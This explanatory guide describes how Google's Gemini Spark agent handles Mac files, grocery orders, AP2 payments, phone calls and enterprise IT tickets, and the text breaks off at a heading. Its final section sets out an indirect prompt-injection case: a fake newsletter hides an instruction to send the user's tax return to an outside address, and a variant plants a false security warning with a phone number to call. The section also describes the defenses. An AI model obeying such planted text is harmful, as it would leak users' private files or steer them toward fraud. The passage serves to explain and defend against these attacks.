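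None of this affects the user's own Chrome, where they have to delete cookies and history in the usual way. Chrome's history shows a Gemini icon next to the sites that Gemini opened, so the agent's visits are easy to find.

### A budget spreadsheet from invoices on a Mac

Spark sorts files on a Mac through the Gemini Mac app, which gives it access to files that may never have been in Google's cloud. According to Google's *Use the Gemini app on Mac*, the app requires macOS 15 or later, 8 GB of memory and an Apple chip, so it doesn't run on Intel Macs.

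The user first chooses which folders Spark may use. Permission applies to whole folders, although Google's June announcement said Spark could open only "the files you give it permission to use". Google's *Gemini for macOS* refers to "specific directories that you explicitly connect". 9to5Google's *Gemini Spark rolling out to macOS app for local tasks, automation* adds that these appear as "Connected folders" in the app and the user can unlink them at any time from the sidebar.

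If the invoices are in Downloads, connecting that folder could also expose payslips, medical letters and anything else the user has downloaded. Moving the invoices to their own folder and connecting only that one would be safer.

With the folder connected, the user asks Spark for a budget spreadsheet based on the latest invoices. Spark then has to find the right files, read the supplier, date and amount in each, and enter them in Google Sheets. Before the release, 9to5Google found a ready-made prompt for this, "Convert my files to a sheet", in the app. The result is an ordinary Google spreadsheet, which the user can open on a phone while the Mac is off.

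Folder permission controls what Spark can open, but it doesn't keep the contents on the Mac. The models behind Spark run in Google's data centers, so the app almost certainly has to send the text of the invoices there.

Google has not published an error rate for this kind of work, and invoices are easy to add up incorrectly. Many show totals both before and after tax, and a browser may have saved the same file twice, as "invoice.pdf" and "invoice (1).pdf". If Spark counts a $400 invoice twice, the budget will be $400 too high, and nothing in the spreadsheet will look wrong. The user could ask for a column of source file names, which would make duplicates easier to spot.

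Google also suggests setting a schedule to keep the spreadsheet up to date. Spark would then have to recognize which invoices it had already entered. If the user shares the spreadsheet with a partner or an accountant, each update may also have to wait for approval, because Google requires users to review Spark's edits to shared files.

Sorting files carries a different risk, since Spark changes the originals. Google's example is sorting all the PDFs in Downloads into specific folders, and Spark can also rename files in bulk. One prompt that 9to5Google quotes includes "show me your organization plan first", which seems wise to add to any such request.

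The app also appears to back up files in connected folders. A default setting makes Gemini ask for approval before continuing a task if it can't back up a file. This is better protection than Spark offers for Gmail or Calendar, where the user has to reverse changes by hand. But Google doesn't explain in its description of the setting where the backups go or how to restore them, so it's safer to make a separate copy before reorganizing years of invoices.

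### Starting the job from a phone

In June Google said people would soon be able to start a task on their Mac from their phone. For example, they could ask Spark to find a sales report on the computer, pull out the total revenue and email it to them. Before the release, Android Authority's *Google could soon let you control desktop Gemini from your phone* reported that code in the Google app for Android pointed to a menu for choosing among several online computers.

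By August, Google's help page listed the feature. Anyone who has set up Spark on their Mac can use another device to ask Gemini to do things on the Mac. A freelancer on a train could use a phone to have Spark add last week's invoices to the budget, then check the result in Google Sheets. The Mac at home has to be on, because the phone only sends the request.

### What still works with the computer off

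Google warns that schedules will not run with the device off. This probably applies to the budget spreadsheet, because Spark can't read a folder on a Mac that is shut down or asleep. Google doesn't say whether a weekly update set for Sunday night will fail or wait if the Mac is off.

The Mac app's "Keep this Mac awake to run tasks" setting prevents the computer from sleeping, but only while the app is open. A laptop that isn't plugged in could still run out of power overnight.

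The simplest solution is to keep the invoices in Google Drive instead of on the Mac, so that Spark can read them and update the spreadsheet entirely in the cloud. Dropbox might also work, since Google made it a connected app in the same round of updates. The apartment job has no equally simple solution. Without the user's own Chrome, Spark has to use the remote browser and may have to stop at the first sign-in page.

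### Where these features are available, and what is new since September

Google introduced the Chrome connection in the US first and said other regions would follow. On 9 September, Kansal (2026) still described it as available to Pro and Ultra subscribers in the US in *Tackle your to-do list with new features in our Google AI plans*. It is unclear whether it has reached any other country or was part of the free release in November. Free users may therefore have only the remote browser.

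Auto browse also came to Chrome on Android for US subscribers on 18 August, as Android Authority's *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* (2026) reported. This may not have helped Spark users, because Google's help page says Spark can use auto browse only in desktop Chrome.

Google first released the Mac version to Ultra subscribers in the US on 30 June, according to its announcement that day and Moon's *Gemini Spark comes to Google's Gemini app for macOS* (2026). Google had also released a Gemini app for Windows by late 2026, but of the two, only the Mac app has a listed help page for assigning tasks.

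The largest addition since September is computer use on the Mac, which Google announced on 19 November in *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026). The user types "@Computer use" in a request, and Gemini operates other apps on the Mac in a background window, so the user can do something else in the meantime. *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini's Mac app* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Gemini can handle jobs with dozens of actions and move data between websites and local programs. The user chooses which apps Gemini may use and approves key actions. The feature started in the US and requires a paid Google AI plan.

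The new feature would help with the budget spreadsheet if the invoices were in an accounting program instead of a folder. Gemini could open the program and copy out the figures, even if the program had no connection to Google. But the Mac would have to stay on for this too. Deutscher contrasts the feature with Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, two rival agents that can continue on a virtual machine in the cloud when the computer is offline. Spark has such a machine for its other work, but a program installed only on the user's Mac can't run there. It is also unclear whether a scheduled task can use the feature or the user has to start it from the Mac each time.

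## How Spark orders groceries, pays and phones a business

Spark can run some errands without clicking through a website, which is slow for an agent and can fail at the first sign-in page. For example, it can fill a cart through Gemini's direct connection to Instacart, a grocery delivery service. In November Google also let Spark pay for things and phone businesses, starting in the US.

### Groceries through Instacart

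Someone who wants milk, eggs, bananas and a coconut every Saturday first turns on Instacart in Gemini's Connected Apps settings and, presumably, signs in to their Instacart account. Then they ask Spark for the groceries. They can type @ and choose Instacart to make sure Gemini uses it, though Google says Gemini will also use an available app automatically.

The connection uses MCP. A service that supports MCP runs a server that lists the actions it offers and the information each one needs. The AI system runs a client that sends requests to that server. Each client connects to one server, but an application can run several clients, according to Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Cloud Assist remote MCP server*. So Spark would need one client for Instacart and another for OpenTable.

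Google has not described a grocery order step by step, but MCP connections generally work like this:

1. The client asks Instacart's server for its list of tools. One tool might search for products and another might add a product to the cart.
2. The harness gives the model the descriptions of these tools, together with the user's request.
3. The model outputs a request to search for milk, and the client sends it to the server.
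4. The server returns a list of products with sizes and prices.
5. The model picks one and requests the tool that adds it to the cart, then does the same for the eggs, bananas and coconut.
6. Spark shows the user the order and asks for confirmation before placing it.

On Instacart's website, Spark would have to find the search box, close any pop-ups and work out which price belongs to which product. A redesign of the page could cause it to make mistakes. Through MCP, Spark receives each price as a labeled number. The order can also go ahead while the user's laptop is closed.

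Spark can try anything on Instacart's website that a person could do, but through MCP it can use only the tools Instacart offers. If none of them changes the delivery instructions, Spark has to open a browser or leave that step to the user.

MCP also doesn't help Spark decide what the user meant. A search for milk can return dozens of products, and Spark may order skimmed milk for someone who wanted whole. Naming brands and sizes in the request, or in a skill, should prevent most of these mistakes.

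### From three partners to more than 50

Google added Dropbox and Zillow Rentals to its three original outside partners at the end of June. By November, it was advertising more than 50 outside apps, including Lyft for rides, QuickBooks for accounting and Shopify for running an online store.

The exact number of apps is uncertain. *What free Gemini Tasks means for your workday* (Owen, 2026) attributes a figure of more than 60 to Google's announcement of the free release. The higher figure may include Google's own apps, or the product page may have been out of date. Neither figure shows how much Spark can do in each app. Availability depends on the user's country, language and device.

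### Adding a service by its address

Since the end of June, users have also been able to connect services that Google doesn't list, if those services run an MCP server. MarginEdge, which makes restaurant software, tells its customers to open the Connected Apps page, scroll to "Custom apps for Spark", paste in the address of its server, click "Next" and check the details in the window that opens.

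The user usually has to sign in to the service too. ZoomInfo, which sells data about companies and their staff, uses OAuth for this. OAuth is a standard that lets people give one service access to their account on another without sharing their password.

ZoomInfo also lists Google's conditions as of August. Users needed a personal Google account, a Pro or Ultra subscription and the Keep Activity setting turned on. Custom apps worked only in the US and in English, and users could add them only on the web. Google may have relaxed some of these rules when it made Spark free, but its product page doesn't mention custom apps.

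Spark can fail to connect even with the correct address. In *Superhuman Docs MCP with Gemini Spark*, a post on a Superhuman forum, a user reported that sign-in succeeded but Spark still did not connect. The user guessed that Superhuman's system did not accept the Google address it had to send people back to after sign-in. If so, only Superhuman could fix the problem.

### What AP2 records

Filling a cart is fairly harmless because the user can empty it again. Payment is harder because online shops and banks normally assume that the cardholder clicked "Buy". When an agent clicks instead, the shop can't easily tell whether the customer wanted the item, and the bank can't tell whether the agent exceeded its instructions.

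AP2 addresses this with signed records called mandates. A digital signature is a code that a person or company computes from a document with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the document and whether it has changed since. Google's original design, published in September 2025, has three mandates:

| Mandate | What it contains | Who signs | What others can check |
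|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | What the user wants, on what conditions and until when | The user | Whether a later purchase fits the request |
| Cart | The exact items, price and delivery details | The merchant, then the user | Whether anyone has changed the order |
| Payment | The amount, the payment method and the fact that an agent took part | The user | Whether the payment matches the approved cart, and how risky it looks |

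If the user is present, the merchant signs the cart, which commits the merchant to those goods at that price. The user then reviews and approves the cart, typically by unlocking a key stored on their phone. The payment mandate goes to the card network and the bank, which can use it to decide whether to allow the charge.

If the user is absent, the agent relies on the intent mandate the user signed earlier. Cloud Wars gives the example of buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale, within the user's price limit. The user can also set one limit for purchases from several sellers. *The rise of agentic commerce* (2025), by the US law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes an agent that books a flight and a hotel for $700 in total. If the flight costs $480, the hotel can cost no more than $220, and the agent should book only if it can get both.

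A signature can show that someone used the customer's key to approve a cart, but not that the customer read the cart carefully, or even that the customer was the person holding the phone. Cloud Wars therefore overstates the case when it writes that the sequence of intent, cart and payment creates an audit trail that "can't be repudiated".

The records are still useful in a dispute. If the merchant signed a cart for $116 and charged $126, the merchant is at fault. If the user approved a cart with 12 coconuts instead of one, the user will struggle to deny it. If an agent working alone spent $130 under a $120 limit, the intent mandate is evidence against the agent and the company that runs it. AP2 supplies the evidence, but card network rules, contracts and the law determine who bears the loss.

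More than 60 organizations backed the protocol at launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal but not yet Visa, according to Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce*. Google has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, and said in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the transfer would keep AP2 independent of any one platform. AP2 has also reached version 0.2, according to its official site, so the names and contents of the mandates may have changed since 2025.

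### Groceries with a $120 limit

Suppose the Saturday order has grown into a full weekly shop, and the user sets a limit of $120. The groceries cost $96, the delivery and service fees come to $10, and the tip is $10. The total is $116, which is $4 under the limit.

Under AP2, if the user is present, the store would sign the $116 cart and the user would approve it. If the user is away, Spark could accept the cart under an intent mandate that allows these groceries at up to $120.

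Suppose the store has run out of the $5 eggs and the only ones left cost $11. The total rises to $122, $2 over the limit. Spark should remove something, find a cheaper substitute or ask the user.

Signed carts fit groceries poorly because the price can change after checkout. The store may weigh the bananas later, or the person picking the order may replace the eggs. If that happens after the user has approved $116, the final charge no longer matches the cart. The store could ask for a new approval or get permission for a slightly higher amount at the start. Google hasn't explained what Spark does then.

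Google doesn't say whether Spark's spending cap includes fees, taxes and tips. If it covers only the goods, the order with the expensive eggs counts as $102 and is well under the cap, although the card is charged $122.

### How Spark pays in practice

Spark uses AP2 for purchases, according to Newsroom America's summary of Woodward's announcement. Google has not said which version of AP2 Spark uses or what mandates it creates, so Spark's process may differ from the grocery example, which shows what the protocol allows.

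In a simpler example, Woodward said he asked Gemini for a USB-C charger, and it compared several models and asked what wattage and color he wanted. It then paid through Google Pay and found a discount code that saved $10.

If the card supports it, the payment uses a token instead of the real card number. Newsroom America names American Express, Mastercard and Visa as Google's partners, but Owen says American Express support was still to come. Buyers keep their card's usual points, cashback and purchase protection, and Google Wallet collects the receipts and tracking information.

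Google offers two main protections against unwanted spending. The first is a hard spending cap that the user can set in advance. Google's announcement, as these reports describe it, doesn't specify whether the cap applies per purchase, per task or per month. For a weekly $120 grocery order, a $120 cap per purchase would allow $480 of spending in four weeks, while a $120 monthly cap would block the second order.

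The second is confirmation. Google says Gemini is designed to pause before it clicks "Buy", and Steele reports that Gemini needs the user's approval before giving out payment details. A grocery order scheduled for Friday night may therefore sit in the cart until the user wakes up, and the delivery slot may be gone by then.

Owen reports that users can mark routine actions as "Always allow". It is unclear whether a purchase can count as routine. If it can, a user who chooses "Always allow" for groceries will depend mostly on the cap.

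It is also unknown whether an Instacart order uses this payment system. Spark might pay with Google Pay, or Instacart might charge a card on file. In the second case, Google's cap and AP2 might not apply, so it is sensible to check the payment method on the first order.

Google's older purchasing feature, agentic checkout, has a clearer rule on price. According to a June Google help page, it completes a purchase only if the final price is no higher than the total the user confirmed. The page also says agentic checkout doesn't accept promotional codes, but Woodward's charger purchase used one. Google has either updated the feature or built a different one for Spark, so the price rule may not apply to Spark.

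Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps* excludes products that require an ID check, such as alcohol and tobacco. That page covers ordinary Gemini chat, but if Spark follows the same rule, users will have to buy any wine on their grocery list themselves.

Purchases appear to have launched in the US, but this is less certain than most reports imply. Europa Press reported a US launch, and Owen cites The Verge for the same information. Rijo points out that Google didn't say in its announcement where payments would be available, although it did for calls, texts and forwarded emails. These reports mention no other country for the feature.

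Google also promised in its announcement that Gemini could "pay the bills", but the example that Newsroom America describes doesn't include a payment. After a surprise $389 electric bill, Gemini examined past statements and found that a heat pump was switching on at about 4 p.m., when electricity was expensive. That finding could save more money than paying the bill automatically.

### When the order is wrong

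If Spark buys the wrong thing, the user has to contact the merchant first. Google's *Pay on an app or website* explains that Google Pay doesn't hold the money and that Google can't issue refunds or handle disputes. The payment is between the merchant and the bank or other institution that issued the card. If the merchant won't help, the user can ask the issuer to reverse the charge. A refund can take two to four weeks to appear on a statement.

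This works well when the shop made the mistake. If someone ordered eggs and received none, the shop owes them a refund. But if Spark mistakenly chose skimmed milk and the user approved the cart, the shop delivered what it sold. The user then depends on the shop's returns policy, which may not cover fresh food.

The card issuer may not help either. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized charges to $50, but a purchase the user confirmed will usually look authorized. Who should pay is less clear if Spark buys something without asking or goes over the cap. Under Google Pay's general rules, users take any suspected unauthorized payment to their bank. The rules don't offer compensation for an agent's mistake, and Google already tells users of Gemini in Chrome that they are responsible for what it does.

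When ordinary Gemini chat shows "Something went wrong" for a purchase, Google advises the user to check their Google account for the order and their email for a message from the merchant. Making the same checks before retrying a purchase with Spark could prevent a second $116 delivery.

### Phoning a garage for an appointment

Gemini can phone businesses that have no connected app or online booking. Woodward needed a service appointment early on a Friday for his family's 2019 Honda Odyssey, so he asked Gemini to call the two nearest dealerships. Gemini found them on Google Maps, called both at once and waited on hold. It booked a time and added it to his calendar in less than five minutes.

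This account of a single call comes from the executive in charge of the product, and Google chose it for an announcement. Google has not published a success rate for calls to noisy places, as GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026) points out about restaurants. A call to a garage with an engine running could be just as difficult.

Spark phones businesses through Duplex, a calling system that Google introduced in 2018, according to Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini*. Duplex now runs on Gemini 4 models, Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You*. Google adds specialist audio and timing models so that the agent can tell when to stop talking. Silence on the line might mean that the receptionist has finished speaking or is just looking through the diary.

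Before a call, Gemini shows the user the number it will dial and the information it plans to share, and the user can add conditions. For the Honda, they might say that 8:00 is best, anything before 10:00 is fine, and Monday won't work. Gemini may agree only to what this brief allows. If the dealership offers 9:30, Gemini can accept. If it offers only Monday, or asks for something else outside the brief, Gemini is supposed to end the call and report back.

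Gemini cannot give a card number or pay over the phone. If a business asks for a deposit, as a restaurant does in GeekRadar's example, the user would have to call back and pay, and someone else might take the slot in the meantime.

At the start of the call, Gemini tells the person who answers that it is Google's AI assistant and that the call is being recorded. Afterwards, the user gets a summary and a transcript. The transcript is worth checking when the outcome is less clear than a booking, such as a garage's promise to call back.

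Spark's calling feature may be confused with Call for Me, a similar tool for the Pixel 11. Oberoi (2026), in *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like*, writes that it also navigates phone menus and speaks to businesses. Users can follow a live transcript and take over the call at any point, which would solve the deposit problem. The reports on Spark's calls mention only a transcript after the call.

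### Where Spark can call

Calls work only in the US. The user must be an adult with a personal Google account and a device set to English. The business must have a US number and Google must have verified it, so Spark probably can't phone a private landlord about an apartment.

The five excluded states are Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. State rules on automated calls are a likely reason, but the reports don't give one.

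The free release covered six countries, but calls were not available in all of them. Canadians, for example, got Spark for free without calls, a distinction NetNewsLedger's *Google brings AI business calls to Gemini Tasks, with Canadian rollout limited* (2026) made in November. Two months earlier, Blake's *Gemini Can Now Make Phone Calls for You, Canada Has to Wait* (2026) reported on a Google help document that listed checking opening hours, asking whether a product was available and getting quotes among the uses of Gemini's calls.

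### Businesses that don't want agents

A business can opt out of the calls through its Google Business Profile, the page where it manages its listing on Google, or by asking the agent to stop during a call. Faisal notes that businesses need no new software to receive the calls. But the default favors Google's users, since a small garage has to take calls from Gemini until it objects.

A company may block an AI agent from its website even if the agent is able to pay. Steele reports that Amazon blocked Meta's Muse, a competitor of Spark, from shopping on its site, and that United Airlines announced a policy restricting AI agents. Neither case was about phone calls.

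Google says it is working with major websites and security companies to help the web adapt to personal assistants. It also plans to add the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shared standard for shopping through agents, to Gemini. For now, Rijo reports, Google acknowledges that Spark sometimes has to leave the final click to the user.

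## How Spark handles a recurring fault at a company

When Google announced Spark in May, it also promised a version for companies. Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, gave an example from IT operations. In his example, Spark monitors the company's fault reports and detects that a critical problem keeps coming back. It sends the developers a request to fix it, drafts an incident report and messages the IT manager, who has to approve the plan for telling the people affected.

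This is Google's illustration, and Kurian named no company that had used Spark this way. Most companies probably still could not get Spark in late 2026. But Google has described the company version's controls in some detail, and the example is a good test of them because it involves several systems with different owners and permissions.

### From the first ticket to the manager's approval

Suppose a retailer's stock system fails three times in a week, and each time someone reports it in ServiceNow, software that IT departments use to track faults. A technician has asked Spark to watch for recurring critical faults. After the third report, Spark opens an escalated ticket in Jira, where the developers track their work. It then writes the incident report in Google Docs and contacts the manager through Google Chat.

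Google hasn't specified whose access Spark uses at each step, so the third column below is an inference from its statements that Spark works on a user's behalf and through a company's existing connectors, which link Gemini to other systems.

| Step | Where the data is | Access Spark probably uses | Approval in Google's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the fault reports | ServiceNow, possibly with a copy at Google | The technician's ServiceNow account | None mentioned |
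| Open a ticket for the developers | Jira | The technician's Jira account | None mentioned |
| Draft the incident report | Google Docs | The technician's Google account | None mentioned |
| Message the manager | Google Chat | The technician's Google account | None mentioned |
| Tell the people affected | Email or chat | The technician's Google account | The IT manager |

Whether Google holds a copy of the tickets depends on the type of connector. Some connectors copy data from systems such as ServiceNow and Jira, along with lists of who may see each item, according to Google Cloud Security Community's *Architecting Gemini Enterprise for Regulated Industries*. Others use federation, leaving the data where it is and querying it when needed. ServiceNow has supported federation since 16 June, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise release notes*. Even with federation, the text of any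 ticket Spark reads has to reach the model.

With either type, users should be able to retrieve only what they have permission to see. But this limit applies when Spark reads a ticket, not when it writes the report. If the technician can open a confidential security ticket, Spark could include details from it in the incident report, and anyone with access to the report could read them.

Kurian wrote that Spark needs explicit approval for "high-risk actions like sending emails". Opening a Jira ticket apparently doesn't count as high-risk, which is reasonable, since a developer can close a mistaken ticket in seconds. But if Spark checks ServiceNow every hour and doesn't recognize the ticket it opened earlier, it could open 24 tickets a day for one fault. The technician could tell Spark to search Jira for an open ticket before opening one, and could also define a recurring fault precisely, for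 example as three critical reports about the same system within seven days.

The manager approves the message, but Spark is probably working for the technician. Google doesn't say whether Spark can send the message once the manager replies in Chat or whether the technician also has to confirm it. The manager should check the original tickets as well as the wording, because a clear and polite message can still name the wrong cause.

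### The Agent Gateway

SecurityBrief Asia describes the Agent Gateway as a control point for network traffic. Kurian said all of Spark's traffic goes through it. The request to open a Jira ticket would therefore have to pass the gateway's rules before it reached Jira.

Since 25 June, administrators have been able to allow or deny traffic from Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for companies, to particular agents and MCP servers. In July Google Cloud added a separate policy that limits which internet domains the connectors can reach. The retailer could allow ServiceNow and Jira and block everything else. If Spark tried to send the incident report to an unknown server, for example because of a prompt injection in a ticket, these rules should block the transfer.

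They would not stop Spark from taking a wrong action through a permitted channel. If Spark assigns the stock fault to the team that handles payments, the request still goes to Jira, which the retailer allows. The payments team loses time, and the stock system stays broken.

Administrators of Jira Data Center, the edition of Jira that companies run themselves, can limit this kind of mistake by restricting Gemini to certain projects. Any attempt to change something in another project then fails. Google released this restriction as a preview in July. It would keep Spark out of the payments team's project, but Spark could still give the ticket the wrong priority or description in a project it is allowed to use.

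Kurian also said that Spark can work on the open web, which is hard to do if a company only permits connections to a short list of destinations. A company may have to choose between letting Spark research a fault online and strictly controlling where its traffic goes.

### Data loss prevention

Data loss prevention (DLP) rules stop sensitive data from leaving a company. DLP software commonly searches text for patterns, such as card numbers, and blocks or masks any matches. If a shop employee pasted a customer's card number into a fault report, Spark might copy it into the message for staff. A DLP rule at the gateway could block that message.

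Google added a related protection to Gemini Enterprise on 31 August. Its content policies can stop an app from showing users sensitive material and stop users from uploading files that contain it. This could catch the card number before it appeared in a draft.

Patterns are less useful for detecting information that is sensitive only in context. The sentence "We won't repair the stock system in Leeds because the warehouse closes in March" contains nothing that looks like a card number, but 200 people could learn from it that they are about to lose their jobs. DLP can also block harmless text, such as a 16-digit order number. It doesn't check accuracy, so a report that blames the wrong supplier would pass.

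### Credentials that the agent never sees

Kurian said that users' credentials stay encrypted and are "never exposed directly to the agent", but he didn't explain how this works. In a common design, a separate service stores an access token, a string of characters that lets software act in someone's account. When the model outputs a request to open a Jira ticket, the service adds the technician's token and sends the request to Jira, so the token is never in the text that the model processes.

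This prevents Spark from copying the token into a report or giving it to an attacker who asks for it. As with saved passwords in Chrome, Spark could still misuse the access. Since June, for example, the ServiceNow connector has been able to create and update incidents as well as read them. Spark only needs to read incidents for this job, so the technician could connect a ServiceNow account with read-only access.

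The promise also covers only credentials that Google manages. Engineers sometimes paste passwords into tickets, and Spark would read them like any other text. DLP might catch one, but an arbitrary password is much harder to recognize than a card number.

All these protections depend on Google's systems being secure. In February Google announced that it had fixed a flaw in Gemini Enterprise that could have let an attacker intercept data by registering the name of a storage location before Google did. In May it disclosed that it had accidentally exposed several programming interfaces and had since restricted access to them. Both problems predate Spark's announcement. A customer's own rules for an agent would probably not have prevented either.

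### What changes from a personal account

People with personal accounts choose their own connected apps and can add an unlisted service by pasting in its address. In Gemini Enterprise, administrators can restrict which outside data sources anyone may connect. Custom MCP servers don't work until an administrator removes an organization-wide block. In April, Google (2026) added a page to the Workspace Admin console with the controls for access to a company's Gmail, Docs and other Workspace data.

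Administrators also get much better records than personal users, who rely mainly on the work panel. Since February, Gemini Enterprise has offered audit logs of users' questions and the answers, so employers may be able to read what their employees ask. In August, Google added traces that follow a request from the user's prompt to the outside service. If two identical Jira tickets appeared, these traces could help the administrator check whether Gemini had sent the request twice.

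These are features of Gemini Enterprise as a whole, and Google hasn't confirmed that they record every step Spark takes. It is also unclear where the company version stores what it learns about a user. Kurian said that Spark adapts to people's preferences over time, so it must store something outside the temporary virtual machines that run its tasks. AI Agent Index's *Gemini Enterprise*, an independent catalogue entry that predates Spark's release, lists many security certifications but found no documentation of how the product's memory works.

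According to Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off*, the Gemini app saves conversations on work accounts for 18 months by default. Administrators can change this to 3 or 36 months, or turn history off. In July, personal users had to keep their history on to use Spark. If the same rule applied at work, an administrator who turned off history would also disable Spark.

Since 22 October, cost controls in Gemini Enterprise have let administrators limit how much of the company's shared allowance one person can use. Such a limit would make an agent that checks ServiceNow every hour less likely to use up the allowance for everyone else.

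The contract terms depend on how the company gets Gemini. The Gemini app is a core service in most editions of Workspace, according to Google's *Turn Workspace apps in Gemini on or off (Beta)*. Where it is an "additional service" instead, Google's ordinary terms apply. According to a 2025 Google help page, Google used the conversations of work users under those ordinary terms to improve its products and machine-learning technologies while their activity setting was on. Google may have changed this since, so a company should check which terms apply before it lets Gemini read its fault reports. Personal accounts have their own privacy terms.

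Google Cloud promises that it never uses Gemini Enterprise customers' data to train models. It attributes this guarantee to the Agent Gateway and Model Armor, which filters what goes into and comes out of models. That explanation is odd, because filters can stop data from reaching the wrong place, but Google already has to process the data to run the agent. What Google does with the data afterwards depends on its contract and on whether Google honors it.

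### What companies can use today

In May, Kurian said that Spark would come "soon" to the Gemini Enterprise app, where employees find and run AI agents, and to Workspace as a preview for business customers. Neither version seems to have become widely available under that name since then. Spark doesn't appear in Google's release notes for Gemini Enterprise from January to 22 October, although they include changes as small as new icons.

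The evidence about Workspace is weaker. Workalizer's *Navigating Gemini Spark with Google Workspace*, a software vendor's summary of a support forum thread, reported that Spark required a personal account and that administrators had no setting to enable it for staff. One person in the thread disagreed. Some companies may have had access through Google's program for testing early Gemini features, but it is unclear whether the program ever included Spark. The program is off by default, and Google says only an administrator can turn it on.

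Google may have replaced the company version of Spark with the Gemini agent, which it announced on 8 October. Kurian (2026), in *Gemini at Work 2026*, called it a "single, universal agent for work". (A consumer tool from November 2025 had almost the same name.) *Google Cloud announces 'Gemini agent' as ‘universal agent for work’* (Li, 2026) reported that the Gemini agent works in the Gemini Enterprise app, Workspace and outside services. It can pass work to specialized sub-agents, according to *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* (Sood, 2026). It closely resembles the company version of Spark, and Google began dropping the Spark name for consumers in the same month. But Google hasn't confirmed the connection, and when Sood wrote, only enterprise customers in a private preview could use the Gemini agent.

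The retailer can already automate much of the job without Spark. On 3 September Google made Workflow Builder generally available in Gemini Enterprise. It lets employees build a series of steps that runs on a schedule and can search and act in ServiceNow, Jira, Gmail, Google Chat and Google Drive. Google also says its workflow agents can mix automation with human intervention, which could cover the manager's approval. The technician would have to design the steps in advance, whereas Spark is supposed to work them out from the goal. For a fault that always needs the same response, a fixed workflow may be better because it is easier to test.

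No named customer appears to have published results with numbers for Spark. Kurian quoted six companies in his May announcement, but all six were praising Antigravity. AirAsia Next, for instance, said that agents generated more than half of its production-ready code. In November, *Small businesses, big results* (Kim, 2026) presented four small businesses that used Workspace with Gemini to "save thousands". In its summary, Google credits the whole package, which includes much more than an agent, so these savings can't be attributed to Spark.

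## How an email with hidden instructions can mislead Spark, and what guards against it

Anyone who knows a person's email address can put text in front of that person's agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, document or web page, and an AI system obeys them as if its user had given them. Google warns on Spark's main help page that the user may not be able to see these instructions even though the agent can.

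Google says a misled agent might, for example, post private information from emails or documents on a public website, send the user's emails to an outside service, reveal what it has worked out about the user from connected apps, or run a harmful command on the remote computer. Because that computer keeps data between sessions, the damage from a harmful command could outlast the task. Google suggests deleting the saved browser data and code history to protect against this.

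Google also says that .md files can carry hidden instructions, and people upload skills in that format. A skill is a set of instructions for Spark to follow, so an attacker who persuades someone to install a malicious one barely needs to hide anything. The file is plain text, so it's worth reading a stranger's skill before uploading it.

### Why a model may obey an email

An ordinary email program just displays the text of a message, whatever it says. When Spark prepares the Monday Brief, the weekly inbox summary, its language model receives the user's request, the descriptions of its tools and the text of the emails together. The model is trained to follow instructions, and it has to judge from context which ones come from the user. Even a model that nearly always judges correctly can fail on an email written to confuse it.

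Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* calls this an "indirect prompt injection", a term it credits to Kai Greshake and the NVIDIA team. It is indirect because the attacker plants text that the AI system is likely to retrieve, rather than talking to the system.

Spark can't ignore every instruction in an email, because some of its advertised jobs depend on them. In Google's example of a Gmail monitor, Spark helps with the action items a manager sends. Both the manager's request and an attacker's come from someone other than the user, so Spark has to work out which the user would want it to act on.

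### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads text the attacker controls and can send data out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft. An agent without access to private data has little to leak, even if it reads a stranger's web page. If an agent reads private files and a malicious email but can't send data out, it might write a misleading summary, but the attacker won't receive the files.

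Spark has all three as soon as the user connects Gmail. The inbox holds private data and accepts text from strangers. Spark can send data out by email, through web forms and through connected apps. Even opening a web page can send data out, because a web address can contain extra text, which the site's owner can record.

Google says on its product page that Gemini "does not read your emails indiscriminately" and works under the user's direction. This offers little protection against prompt injection, because the user may tell it to read everything. The Monday Brief, for example, has Spark review a whole week of email, including anything an attacker has sent.

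### One malicious email in the Monday Brief

Suppose an email that looks like a furniture shop's newsletter arrives on Friday. It contains a hidden instruction to find the user's latest tax return in Google Drive and send it to an outside address. The Monday Brief starts at 9:00 on Monday, when the user is on a plane without internet access.

The first chance to stop the attack comes before the model processes the newsletter. Google tells Workspace users that Gemini checks for suspicious content and can leave out the affected messages, telling the user that it excluded content for security reasons. If every message is suspicious, or the conversation contains an attempted attack, Gemini blocks the request. Google doesn't specify whether these checks cover Spark, though it would be surprising if Spark had weaker ones.

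If the checks miss the hidden instruction, the model may still recognize that it doesn't come from the user. The brief would then mention a furniture sale or leave the newsletter out.

If the model instead obeys and requests the tax return, the harness may well fetch it, because Google doesn't promise to ask for confirmation before Spark reads a file. Google says it limits Spark's browsing to actions relevant to the task. A tax return is irrelevant to a summary of the week's email, but it's unclear whether the limit also applies to Drive.

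The attacker still doesn't have the tax return, which has only moved from one Google system to another. Spark should need the user's approval to send it. The request would wait until the plane lands, and the user could then refuse it.

The result depends partly on what the request shows. If it displays the real recipient and attachment, most people would notice something was wrong. If the model writes the description, the attacker may be able to influence it, for example by making the recipient sound like the user's accountant. Google hasn't explained how Spark produces this text.

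An attacker could also avoid the confirmation by using hidden text to make Spark put a false security warning, with a phone number to call, in its summary, the Monday Brief. Spark would send nothing to the attacker and change no data, so it would have no reason to ask for approval. The user can guard against this by checking any alarming item against the original email and contacting the company through its official website.

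An attacker has some control over when a Gmail monitor runs, because a matching email starts the job. A stranger can easily trigger a monitor that reacts to any message with "invoice" in the subject line. A monitor that reacts only to a particular sender is harder to trigger, although an attacker could still break into that sender's account.

Forwarding emails to Gemini creates a similar problem, because the forwarded message comes from the user's own address but may contain text from a stranger. Spark has to treat the user's note at the top as an instruction and the rest as material to work on.

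### Which actions need approval

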